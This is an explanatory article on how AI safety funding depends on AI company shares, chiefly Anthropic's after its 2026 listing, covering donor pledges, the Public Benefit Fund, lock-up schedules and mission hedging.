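# AI safety funding held in AI company shares

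## What does it mean for safety money to depend on AI share prices?

AI safety is research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Charitable donations fund much of it. A large part of the money that people in the field now hope to receive is held in shares of AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Safety budgets therefore depend, at least in part, on the price of those shares.

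### What the donations pay for

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest on that list, moved about $60 million. Coefficient's funding is growing quickly. On a narrower count covering technical safety, security and training, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026.

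Some of this money pays for technical research. Redwood Research designs safety protocols that should hold even when an AI model tries to subvert them, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists other examples. A Stanford team under Percy Liang built Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release. Think tanks such as RAND study how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Among training programmes, MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact has taught online courses to more than 4,500 people.

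Few of these groups have much to sell. Carol explains in *Don't default to nonprofit* that a company gets paid only for goods it can withhold from people who don't pay. A technique that keeps a powerful model under control protects everybody, including those who contributed nothing, so no single buyer has much reason to cover its cost. Economists call this a public good, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI safety worldwide. A group can find something that customers will buy. But customers mostly want their own lives to improve, as *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* points out, and a group that relies on sales will drift towards what they want. Training looks easier to charge for, yet most courses and fellowships in the field are free, according to Manifund's newsletter edition of Carol's essay.

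The obvious customers are the AI companies, but taking their money could compromise a safety group's independence. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, runs on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has free access to the companies' models but has taken no funding from them, and it cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading developers.

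Most of the field depends on donors for next year's payroll, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, sells evaluations and advice to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, although grants and donations still supply most of its funding. Apollo Research began as a nonprofit and later spun off a company, because a company can grow faster.

AI safety donors' money has long come from technology shares. Coefficient's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. The newest fortunes, however, come from the AI companies whose products worry people in the field.

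### Price, volatility, correlation, exposure

A share is part ownership of a company. If a company has 100 shares, each one is a claim to 1% of whatever the company eventually pays its owners. The share's price is what buyers will pay for that claim today, so it depends mostly on the profits investors expect the company to make, sometimes many years ahead.

A company's *valuation* is its share price times its number of shares, so 100 shares at $5 give a valuation of $500. Anthropic listed at $83 a share, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives its valuation at that price as about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which counts shares promised but not yet issued. On 3 December the price reached about $118.86, a gain of 43%, but *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, gave a market value of only $1.57 trillion. Dividing value by price gives roughly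 18 billion shares at the listing and 13 billion in December, so the December figure almost certainly leaves out the unissued shares. Someone who plans to give away a fixed number of shares should therefore follow the share price rather than the headline valuation.

*Volatility* is the standard deviation of a share's yearly return, a measure of how widely the return swings from year to year. A share that alternates between gaining 50% and losing 30% has an average yearly return of 10% and a volatility of 40%. On an ordinary day, such a share moves by around 2.5%. Anthropic's shares have not traded long enough to calculate a yearly figure, but they rose 15.86% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

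*Correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. At 1 they move together perfectly, at 0 they show no such pattern, and at -1 one always falls when the other rises. A correlation of 0.5 means that the movements of one account for only a quarter of the variance in the other. A single day's prices are little evidence of correlation. When Anthropic jumped on 30 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index also rose 1.45%, but a week earlier the Nasdaq had gained roughly 6% while Anthropic slipped by 1.4%.

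*Exposure* is how much a fund's value changes when the price of a given asset changes. If a $100 million fund holds $40 million in Anthropic shares and the share price halves, the fund loses $20 million, a fifth of its value, assuming nothing else changes. A pledge that consists entirely of shares loses half its value. Gains work the same way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A month later, the same 80% was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

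A fund's value can closely track Anthropic's share price even if the fund has little exposure to it. If a fund has 1% of its money in Anthropic and the rest in cash, its value is almost perfectly correlated with Anthropic's price, but the movements are so small that its managers need not worry about them.

### From AI progress to a grant

The connection between the state of AI and a safety group's bank account runs through four links:

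AI progress → a lab's expected profits → its share price → a donor's wealth → a safety group's grant

Better models should raise the profits investors expect from a lab by letting it sell more, unless rivals make the same progress. In that case, competition pushes prices down and customers get most of the benefit, so AI becomes more capable while no lab becomes much more profitable. Businesses may also be slow to adopt new models. After something goes badly wrong, a government may restrict what a lab can sell, which would lower expected profits just as the danger becomes clear.

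The link between expected profits and the share price is unreliable mostly because of timing. The price already reflects what investors expect, so progress that everyone saw coming does not move it, and the price can fall in a year of good progress if investors expected more. Prices also respond to things unrelated to AI. When interest rates rise, investors pay less for profits far in the future, which is when most of an AI lab's profits are expected.

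A higher share price makes a donor richer only if the donor still owns the shares. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, so a rise in Anthropic's share price may not increase it much. People who own Anthropic shares cannot freely sell them yet. Canelakes reports a lock-up, a period after the listing when insiders may not sell, of up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders. The shares could lose value before their owners can sell them.

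The step from wealth to grants can go wrong in more ways than any other, and nearly all of them depend on people's decisions. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Donors may prefer other causes, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions political campaigns and anti-malaria bed nets as likely alternatives. Money already given to a charitable body can remain unspent. US private foundations must pay out only 5% of their assets each year, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fossil fuel divestment gains momentum in philanthropy* notes, and donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later, have no yearly minimum. Funders also need people to choose the grants, and Coefficient names staff time, rather than money, as the main limit on its work. Finally, some of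 the best-known groups won't accept the money; METR's policy, for example, rules out the donors who have just become rich.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links from AI progress to safety grants has a correlation of 0.7, and that nothing else connects the steps. The correlation between AI progress and grants is then 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, while the correlation between share prices and grants, which are two links apart, is about 0.49. So a safety group's budget can depend quite heavily on AI share prices but only loosely on AI progress. Much of the disagreement about these holdings is about how loose that second connection is.

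### Two founders with oil money

A charity's work determines whether it is good or bad for its budget to follow an industry. Suppose two people each founded an oil company and keep their charitable money in its shares. Their charitable budgets depend equally on oil, but one pays for a museum and the other pays for work to limit climate change.

The museum needs about the same amount every year, because its roof and its curators cost what they cost whether the world burns more oil or less. The climate funder's needs vary. When people burn more oil there are more emissions to fight, and another dollar can do more good. With invented figures:

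| What happens | Each founder's budget | What the museum needs | What the climate work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for oil booms | $150m | $100m | $150m |
| Drivers switch to electric cars | $50m | $100m | $50m |
| Rival producers flood the market with cheap oil | $50m | $100m | $150m |

The oil shares are a gamble for the museum. It has $50 million more than it needs in a boom and $50 million less than it needs in either slump, and it would do better with a diversified portfolio, spread over many companies and kinds of asset. The shares suit the climate funder fairly well, because its money matches its needs in the first two cases.

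The problem case is the last row, where a glut of cheap oil hurts the founder's company and leads everyone to burn more, so the climate budget shrinks to a third of what the work needs. The museum's shortfall is only half as large. The climate funder does worse because the shares follow the oil company's fortunes, which are an imperfect stand-in for the amount of oil burned.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran put this reasoning into a formal model in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). In the model, an investment's value to a charity depends on whether it pays well when the charity most needs money. In her example, a foundation that trains the unemployed has most to do in a recession, when shares in general are down, so it may want less exposure to the stock market. A foundation that protects open land from developers may want more, since developers build faster when markets boom.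 The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) explains that, on this view, oil shares could suit a climate foundation but make no sense for a university, whose mission has little to do with the climate.

Not every climate funder accepts this. Ellen Dorsey, whose foundation overhauled its investments, told Democracy Now! that it was wrong to hold companies driving the problems its grantees were trying to solve, especially when 95% of its assets were invested and 5% went to grants. Her objection is partly moral, and a better match between budgets and needs would not resolve it.

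### Insurance or concentrated risk

An AI safety funder with Anthropic shares is in the same position as the climate funder, because its money comes from the industry that produces the problem. People interpret that connection in two quite different ways.

Some people see this dependence as useful insurance. If AI advances faster than expected, the danger comes sooner, but AI shares probably rise, so safety groups have more to spend when they need it most. If AI stalls, the shares fall, but the danger is also less pressing for the time being. Roth Tran calls holding assets for this reason *mission hedging*. Epoch AI gives the same reason in *Funders* for keeping part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio.

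Others see a field whose budget depends on one industry, and largely on one company. If share prices fell, many donors would lose money at the same time, and the cause might be unrelated to whether AI had become safer. The field has already lost a big donor suddenly. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* reports that the FTX Future Fund, which drew on a cryptocurrency fortune, had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months when it collapsed in 2022. The comparison is limited, because fraud brought down FTX, while Anthropic has a real product and customers. But FTX's collapse did not make AI any less dangerous, and the groups that had counted on the fund still had to find money elsewhere.

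Either reading can be right, depending on why the share price falls. If Anthropic's price fell because AI research had stalled, safety groups would have less money, but the problem would also be less urgent. They would also have less money if the price fell because five rivals were selling equally capable models at cost, but the problem would then be at least as urgent as before. Their position would be much like that of the climate funder facing a glut of cheap oil.

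## Who holds AI company shares meant for charity, and how much might reach AI safety?

The Anthropic shares that the company and its staff have promised or set aside for charity were worth about $250 billion at the listing price of $83. Very little of that has reached a working charity, and most holders have not said how much they want to spend on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held a stake in OpenAI worth about another $130 billion when that company restructured in October 2025.

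The Anthropic values below use the listing price throughout. The employee figures rest on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

| Holder | Stake | Value | How binding is the promise? | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity, about 1.35 billion shares | $112bn | Pledge, which they can revoke | Undecided |
| Anthropic employees | About 240 million shares | $20bn | Final once the shares are in a donor-advised fund | The employees' own choices |
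| Anthropic's match of employee gifts | About 560 million shares | $46bn | Company programme, which follows the employees' pledges | Probably the same as the employees' |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million shares | $70bn | The shares are in the fund, but Anthropic owns the fund | Effects of AI on jobs, large nonprofits, direct payments to people |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Undisclosed | Billions | Transfer to a nonprofit, already made | Undisclosed; the couple's other giving covers global health, animals and AI safety |
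| Jaan Tallinn | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Personal shares, at his discretion | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI (October 2025) | $130bn (October 2025) | A nonprofit owns the shares | Health, "AI resilience" |

Multiplying shares by price overstates how much holdings of this size could raise. To sell the roughly 3 billion shares in the first four rows, the charities would have to find buyers for more than two and a half times the 1.127 billion shares that investors bought in the whole of the record listing, by the count Anthropic (2026) published when it closed. Anthropic warns investors that such sales could push the price down, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus.

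### The co-founders' 80%

The co-founders' pledge is the largest of the Anthropic items and the easiest to undo. If the seven co-founders hold equal amounts, each has promised about $16 billion at the listing price and would keep about $4 billion. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares Anthropic's October announcement with its stock market filing, quotes the company's wording as 80% of "equity holdings", which excludes any other property. Some reports, including ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), describe the pledge more broadly as 80% of the founders' wealth.

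In March 2026, Transformer estimated that the seven founders' pledge would be worth $37.8 billion if Anthropic listed at its valuation at the time, $380 billion. The calculation used Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. When Anthropic listed eight months later, the same pledge was worth three times as much, while the company's valuation had roughly quadrupled. The pledge grew more slowly, probably because Anthropic issued new shares, which reduced the founders' percentage stakes, though the gap may also partly reflect error in Forbes's estimate.

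The founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom, and their decisions may depend on taxes, personal circumstances and the market. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, but that he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their word eventually, partly because there is little else to do with that much money.

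The past interests of Anthropic's co-founders suggest they may give to charities in any field that claim to do a lot of good per dollar. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Jared Kaplan recalls that, on a car journey as a student, he and Amodei discussed how to find the causes that do the most good. But the US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

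### Employees and the donation match

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity, and the company matches them with its own shares on terms that depend on when the employee joined. Employees who joined by 2024 could pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one pledged. For later arrivals, it adds one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of their equity, as The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* also reports. People who pledged under the older terms seem to have kept them, since the plan documents that Canelakes describes still give longer-serving employees the higher rate.

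When both pledge the maximum, an early employee's pledge sends four times as many shares to charity as that of a later employee with the same holding, which is more than the threefold difference in matching ratios. With 1,000 shares, the early employee gives 500 and Anthropic adds 1,500, so charity gets 2,000, twice what the employee originally owned. The later employee gives 250 and Anthropic adds 250, so charity gets 500.

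TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, Anthropic employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares and the company would add about $53 billion to match them, an average match of 2.3 to 1. If Anthropic matches each pledged share with either three shares or one, about two thirds of the pledged value must come from people on the older three-to-one terms. With the match included, their pledges account for nearly four fifths of the $76 billion total. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, but a fairly small group of early ones will direct most of this money.

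Anthropic recorded a $541 million expense for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner. In the first nine months of 2026, the expense was $2.1 billion, about 6% of operating expenses, 日本時事新聞 reports. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes it as a non-cash expense that falls on shareholders. Anthropic pays by issuing new shares instead of spending cash, which slightly reduces the percentage of the company that other shareholders own.

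These costs are a poor guide to what charities will receive, because accountants normally record such shares at their value when the company commits them and leave out later gains. The number of shares is a better guide. Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter of 2026 and another 28 million after the end of September. Together, these are about a tenth of the 560 million shares that TechCrunch's estimate implies. Batches from earlier years would add to that, but Anthropic probably has yet to issue much of the match.

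Anthropic says that the pledges, the match and its new fund together dedicate "roughly 20%" of its shares to the public good, but it doesn't break the number down. The fund holds 5% of the company, counting all promised shares as of June 2026. On the same count, the founders' pledge is about 8%, and the employees' pledges and the match are together nearly 5%. The total is about 18%, close enough to 20% to suggest that TechCrunch's estimate is roughly right, or perhaps somewhat low.

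### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

The company announced the fund in October 2026 and put 846,840,960 non-voting Class N shares into it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that such shares generally convert to ordinary voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so the fund should have no special difficulty selling them.

The contribution would be much easier to reverse than a gift to an independent charity, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic's board decides on any payments until it approves a separate governance structure for the fund. Control will then pass to Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, along with Neil Buddy Shah. Shah chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board and also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer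 countries.

Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this legal form for the flexibility to give in different ways. It has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. It has not said when the first grants will go out.

The board may also add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone. The October announcement referred only to "a set baseline", but the filing eight days later identified the starting point as the listing price. The first milestone is therefore $124.50, and the second is $186.75.

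The board can add shares only if the closing price has been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the new shares are issued is also above it. On 3 December the price was about $118.86, still some 5% below the milestone. Even if it had passed the milestone the next day and stayed there, the board could not have added shares before the middle of April 2027. The board can also decline to add any.

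If the price rises 50% and the board adds the full 2%, two things happen to the fund at once. Each share is worth 1.5 times as much, and the fund has 7% of the company instead of 5%, or 1.4 times as many shares. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. If the price halves, the fund loses no shares and is worth half as much. The same sum for other prices, treating the company's total number of shares as fixed, gives:

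| Share price | Fund's slice of Anthropic | Value of the fund | Compared with the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | 5% | $35bn | 0.5 times |
| $83 | 5% | $70bn | 1 |
| $124.50 | Up to 7% | Up to $148bn | 2.1 times |
| $186.75 | Up to 9% | Up to $285bn | 4.05 times |

In the last row, an ordinary shareholder would have 2.25 times the original value. The fund could have almost twice that, because each time the board gives it more shares, the other shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. The fund would also keep those shares if the price later fell. If the price stayed above $124.50 long enough for the board to add 2%, then dropped back to $83, the fund would be worth 1.4 times its value at the listing, or about $98 billion.

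The fund's value for AI safety is much less clear. Anthropic says it does its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial as well as public value. It presents the fund as a way to do other things, such as making large donations to traditional nonprofits or paying particular groups of people directly, and its main example is the effect of AI on workers. An independent safety group could qualify for a grant, but Anthropic has not announced that it will earmark any of the $70 billion for one.

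### Early investors and OpenAI's nonprofit

Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was for a time a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the investment should be worth billions, though its exact size is not public. For scale, 0.1% of Anthropic was worth $1.5 billion at the listing.

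Pollard reports that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This is the firmest of the individual commitments because the nonprofit already owns the shares. But the couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether or when the money will be available to Coefficient's AI safety programme.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of the internet phone service Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million from him and others. He has not disclosed how much Anthropic stock he still owns. Tallinn has funded AI safety work for more than a decade, in recent years largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If he sells Anthropic shares and gives the money away, a large part will probably go to safety groups, which is less certain for the other holders.

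By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that already owns its shares. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would hold about 26% of the company. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so, like Anthropic's fund, it would gain extra from a long boom. Its percentage falls when OpenAI sells new shares to investors. The $130 billion figure is more than a year old.

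The foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for two areas: health and curing diseases, and what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. OpenAI compared this protection to the security industry that grew up around the internet. It did not divide the money between the two areas. If resilience got only a tenth, that would be $2.5 billion, about five times what Coefficient and Longview together granted for AI safety in 2025. Independent safety researchers might not recognise the work as AI safety, however.

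OpenAI's staff may also contribute. The Verge reports that the company agreed, about 18 months later than promised, to let current and former employees donate eligible shares, but gave them a short deadline. Some employees who received six-figure equity deals in 2019 could give millions.

### From charity money to safety money

None of the large pledges has a published breakdown by cause. The best-known forecast of the coming wealth also gives only a total for all causes. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That amount would be given only if the donors do what they have said they will.

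If Ransohoff is right about the total, 1.3% of it going to AI safety would match the amount Coefficient and Longview together gave to the field in 2025, about $469 million. That amount understates the field's total funding because it leaves out smaller donors, governments and the research that AI companies pay for themselves.

The table below gives a more cautious estimate, based on the Anthropic holdings alone. It assumes that donors spend the money evenly over ten years, that the share price stays at $83 and that everyone keeps their pledges. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund because of the uses Anthropic has described for it.

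| Part that goes to AI safety | Employees and match only ($66bn) | With the co-founders' pledge ($178bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.07bn a year | $0.18bn a year |
| 5% | $0.33bn a year | $0.89bn a year |
| 20% | $1.3bn a year | $3.6bn a year |
| 50% | $3.3bn a year | $8.9bn a year |

About 7% of the employees' money would have to go to safety to equal what Coefficient and Longview gave in 2025, or less than 3% of the total if the founders' money is included. But Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and equalling that would take about 15% of the employees' money, or about 6% of the total.

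There are decent reasons to expect a share well above these thresholds. Most of the employee money belongs to people who joined Anthropic in its first years, choosing a company whose founders had left OpenAI over worries about safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient and works at Anthropic, has written that many of his colleagues there are socially part of the AI safety community. He thinks they could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's work. Such donors can already get advice from organisations including Longview and the Astralis Foundation.

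Other signs suggest broader giving. Coefficient, the funder most closely associated with AI safety, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, more than twice what it spent on AI safety in 2025. GiveWell recommends charities that save lives at low cost, mostly in poor countries, so donors who copy Coefficient's whole portfolio would send a good deal of money to bed nets and vitamin supplements. Nonprofits in other fields are also preparing for the windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been building up its supply of mobile phones to reach more people. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

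Anthropic's own gifts as a company follow a similar pattern. Canelakes lists $200 million for research and action on AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last gift, 9% of the total, is close to AI safety as this field understands it, and it is political spending rather than charity. However, companies give partly to please neighbours and customers, and employees choosing for themselves may give quite differently.

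Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a conference in San Francisco in early 2026 on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long supported AI safety. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined, but a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff. Early employees hold most of the pledged shares, so how much reaches AI safety depends far more on the views of a few hundred people than on the average view in the company, and little can be learned about those people from a conference list.

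If a tenth of the employee money went to AI safety, which seems a modest guess, it would provide about $660 million a year on the assumptions in the table. The founders' giving is much harder to predict. Seven people control a pledge larger than the expected total from employees and the match, and a founder who gave a whole $16 billion share to AI safety would add $1.6 billion a year for ten years.

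### Safety funders with other fortunes

Nearly all of this money is still to come. Today's AI safety grants still come mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, which Transformer put at about $10 billion in March 2026. Facebook made its money from advertising, well before the current AI boom, but its parent company, Meta, now trains its own AI models. If investors lost faith in the whole AI industry, Meta's shares might well fall too.

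Coefficient may also depend on Anthropic more than the Facebook fortune suggests. A stake worth several billion dollars is large compared with a fortune of $10 billion. If the undisclosed nonprofit is meant to fund the same grants, a considerable part of the money behind the field's biggest funder already rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

Tallinn's first fortune came from Skype, although his Anthropic shares may now be worth more. Longview advises many donors, whose wealth comes from different places. Both funding sources are far smaller than the Anthropic pledges.

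A hypothetical budget illustrates how much the field's exposure could change. Suppose that donors with older fortunes keep giving $500 million a year and that donors with Anthropic shares add $1.5 billion, about what the table gives for a fifth of the employee money plus a little from the founders. Three quarters of the field's income would then depend on one company. If the share price halved and those donors cut their giving in proportion, the total would fall from $2 billion to $1.25 billion. That would still be more than twice what Coefficient and Longview gave in 2025, but groups that had hired staff expecting the larger amount would have to replace the lost $750 million or lay people off.

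## How do pledged shares become grants, and how long does it take?

An employee's shares normally go through seven steps before a safety group can spend the money, and the process can take years. For Anthropic's staff, the main obstacle is currently permission to sell. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

| Step | Who decides | Can anyone undo it? | What causes delay |
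|---|---|---|---|
| Vesting | Anthropic sets the schedule | Employees who leave usually lose shares they haven't yet earned | Years of service |
| Pledge | Employee | Usually, until the transfer | The employee's own hesitation |
| Transfer to a donor-advised fund | Employee; before the listing, Anthropic's board too | No | Lock-up, appraisal of unlisted shares |
| Match | Anthropic | Not once the fund has the shares | Anthropic issues the shares in batches |
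| Permission to sell | Anthropic and the banks that ran its listing | They can usually allow sales earlier | Up to 180 days for most holders, 365 for co-founders |
| Sale | The charity that runs the fund | No | Finding buyers at an acceptable price |
| Grant | Employee recommends, the charity approves | Not normally, once it is in the recipient's account | Choosing what to support |

### Earning, pledging and giving the shares

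Suppose an engineer named Ruth joined Anthropic in 2023, earned 10,000 shares and pledged half of them. Under the older matching terms, the company adds 15,000 shares to her 5,000. Charity should eventually get 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the listing price of $83.

Ruth earns her shares by staying at the company, a process called vesting. At American start-ups, vesting typically takes four years, and no shares vest during the first year. Anthropic's staff may have options, restricted stock units, ordinary shares or a mixture, according to Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide written for them. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so Ruth must buy the share before she can give it away. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share later, and the share's value counts as taxable income when the employee receives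 it.

She has a tax reason to wait another year. If she donates shares she has owned for a year or less, she can generally deduct only what they cost her, plus any value on which she has already paid income tax. After a year she can deduct their full market value.

Ruth's pledge does not move any shares. Even the well-known Giving What We Can pledge isn't legally binding, as Transformer points out. But the match gives her a strong reason to follow through, because charity would lose four shares for each one she kept.

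Ruth cannot undo the transfer once she signs the shares over to a sponsor, the charity that runs her donor-advised fund. Daffy is one of the sponsors that work with Anthropic. US law allows her a tax deduction only if the sponsor has exclusive legal control of the gift, so afterward she can recommend grants but cannot insist on them. While Anthropic was private, she also needed the company's consent to the transfer. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO quotes one company's warning that any transfer without the board's approval is void.

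Anthropic then adds its matching shares. Pollard reports that these are Class N shares, the same non-voting kind that the Public Benefit Fund holds. Ruth's fund should therefore also get the usual market price for them. Because the company issues them in batches, the match may arrive months after the gift.

### Selling before the listing

Until November 2026, Anthropic's shares had no public market, and holders sold them mainly in company-organised sales called tender offers. In a tender offer, buyers offer a set price and the company decides who may sell and how much. In early February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan for one. Later that month, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, about 1.6% of the company at the $380 billion valuation investors had recently given it. According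 to Transformer, buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell.

An employee who found a private buyer would have faced further obstacles. OnlyCFO explains that private companies usually have a right of first refusal, which typically gives them 30 to 60 days to buy the shares themselves at the price offered. A donor-advised fund was in much the same position as the employee, because it could own valuable shares and still have no cash for grants unless Anthropic let it sell.

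Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* tried to get around this. In its example, an employee, Alice, wants to give $100,000 to the training programme MATS. She contributes $25,000 of shares when Anthropic is valued at $60 billion, and the company's match brings the total to $100,000. An outside donor, Dave, then pays for the grant in cash and takes over the financial interest in the shares, within a charitable account that Manifund would run.

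MATS would get its money immediately, and Dave would take on the price risk. Anthropic's valuation at the listing was 25 times as high, so even after allowing for the new shares it issued in between, the $100,000 stake would probably have grown more than tenfold. If the company had failed, MATS would have kept its $100,000 and Dave's charitable account would have held worthless shares.

### The lock-up

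Anthropic set the listing price on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day. The table's release dates and share counts come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus.

| Date | Shares that may come off lock-up |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
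| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Later | The rest, in batches after each set of quarterly results |

The first batch was for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that Anthropic capped it at 10% of that group's locked-up shares. The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including shares employees could still receive through options and stock units. Only about a tenth of those 15.5 billion will have become available for sale by 2 February.

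If the lock-up lasts the full 180 days that Canelakes reports for most holders, it ends on 17 May 2027. The co-founders' 365-day lock-up ends on 18 November 2027. Shares that employees had already moved to donor-advised funds are probably under the same restrictions, because companies usually require anyone who receives shares as a gift to accept the original owner's lock-up.

Employees may also have to plan their own sales in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic considered requiring ordinary staff to sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. US securities rules require an ordinary employee to wait 30 days between adopting such a plan and making the first sale. A donor-advised fund's sponsor makes its own decision to sell, so it should not need such a plan.

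The later a holder's lock-up ends, the more other holders can sell first, and the lock-up for the co-founders, who made the largest pledge, ends last. MarketWatch calculates that the number of shares available to trade will rise from 1.127 billion at the listing to about 2.75 billion by early February, and warns that this could lower the price. Investors have known the schedule since the listing, so the price may already reflect much of the effect, but nobody knows how many insiders will sell.

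### Given away, but not yet granted

Ruth may have permanently given up her shares before any working charity receives money. Her gift is complete for tax purposes when the sponsor receives the shares, because the sponsor is itself a charity. A safety group gets money only after the sponsor has sold the shares and Ruth has recommended a grant.

Until the fund sells its Anthropic shares, the amount it can give depends on their price. At the opening price of $111.50 on the first day of trading, Ruth's 20,000 shares would have been worth $2.23 million. They were worth $1.77 million at the next day's close of $88.30, and $2.38 million on 3 December, when the price was $118.86. The lock-up probably prevented her fund from selling most of them at any of these prices.

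Ruth's tax deduction depends on what her own 5,000 shares were worth on the day she gave them, but the size of the grant depends on what the fund gets when it sells. If the price halves in between, Ruth keeps the same deduction and the safety group receives half as much.

Selling the shares ends the price risk, unless the sponsor reinvests the proceeds in AI companies, but it doesn't end the delay in making grants. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending charitable money well is hard and "not an automatic step". Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier donors because they see the technology's effects every day. His company benefits when people open donor-advised funds, but there is some precedent for early giving. Transformer notes that the Facebook co-founders Moskovitz and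 Mark Zuckerberg set up their main charitable organisations around the time the company went public, whereas earlier technology billionaires often waited until they had retired.

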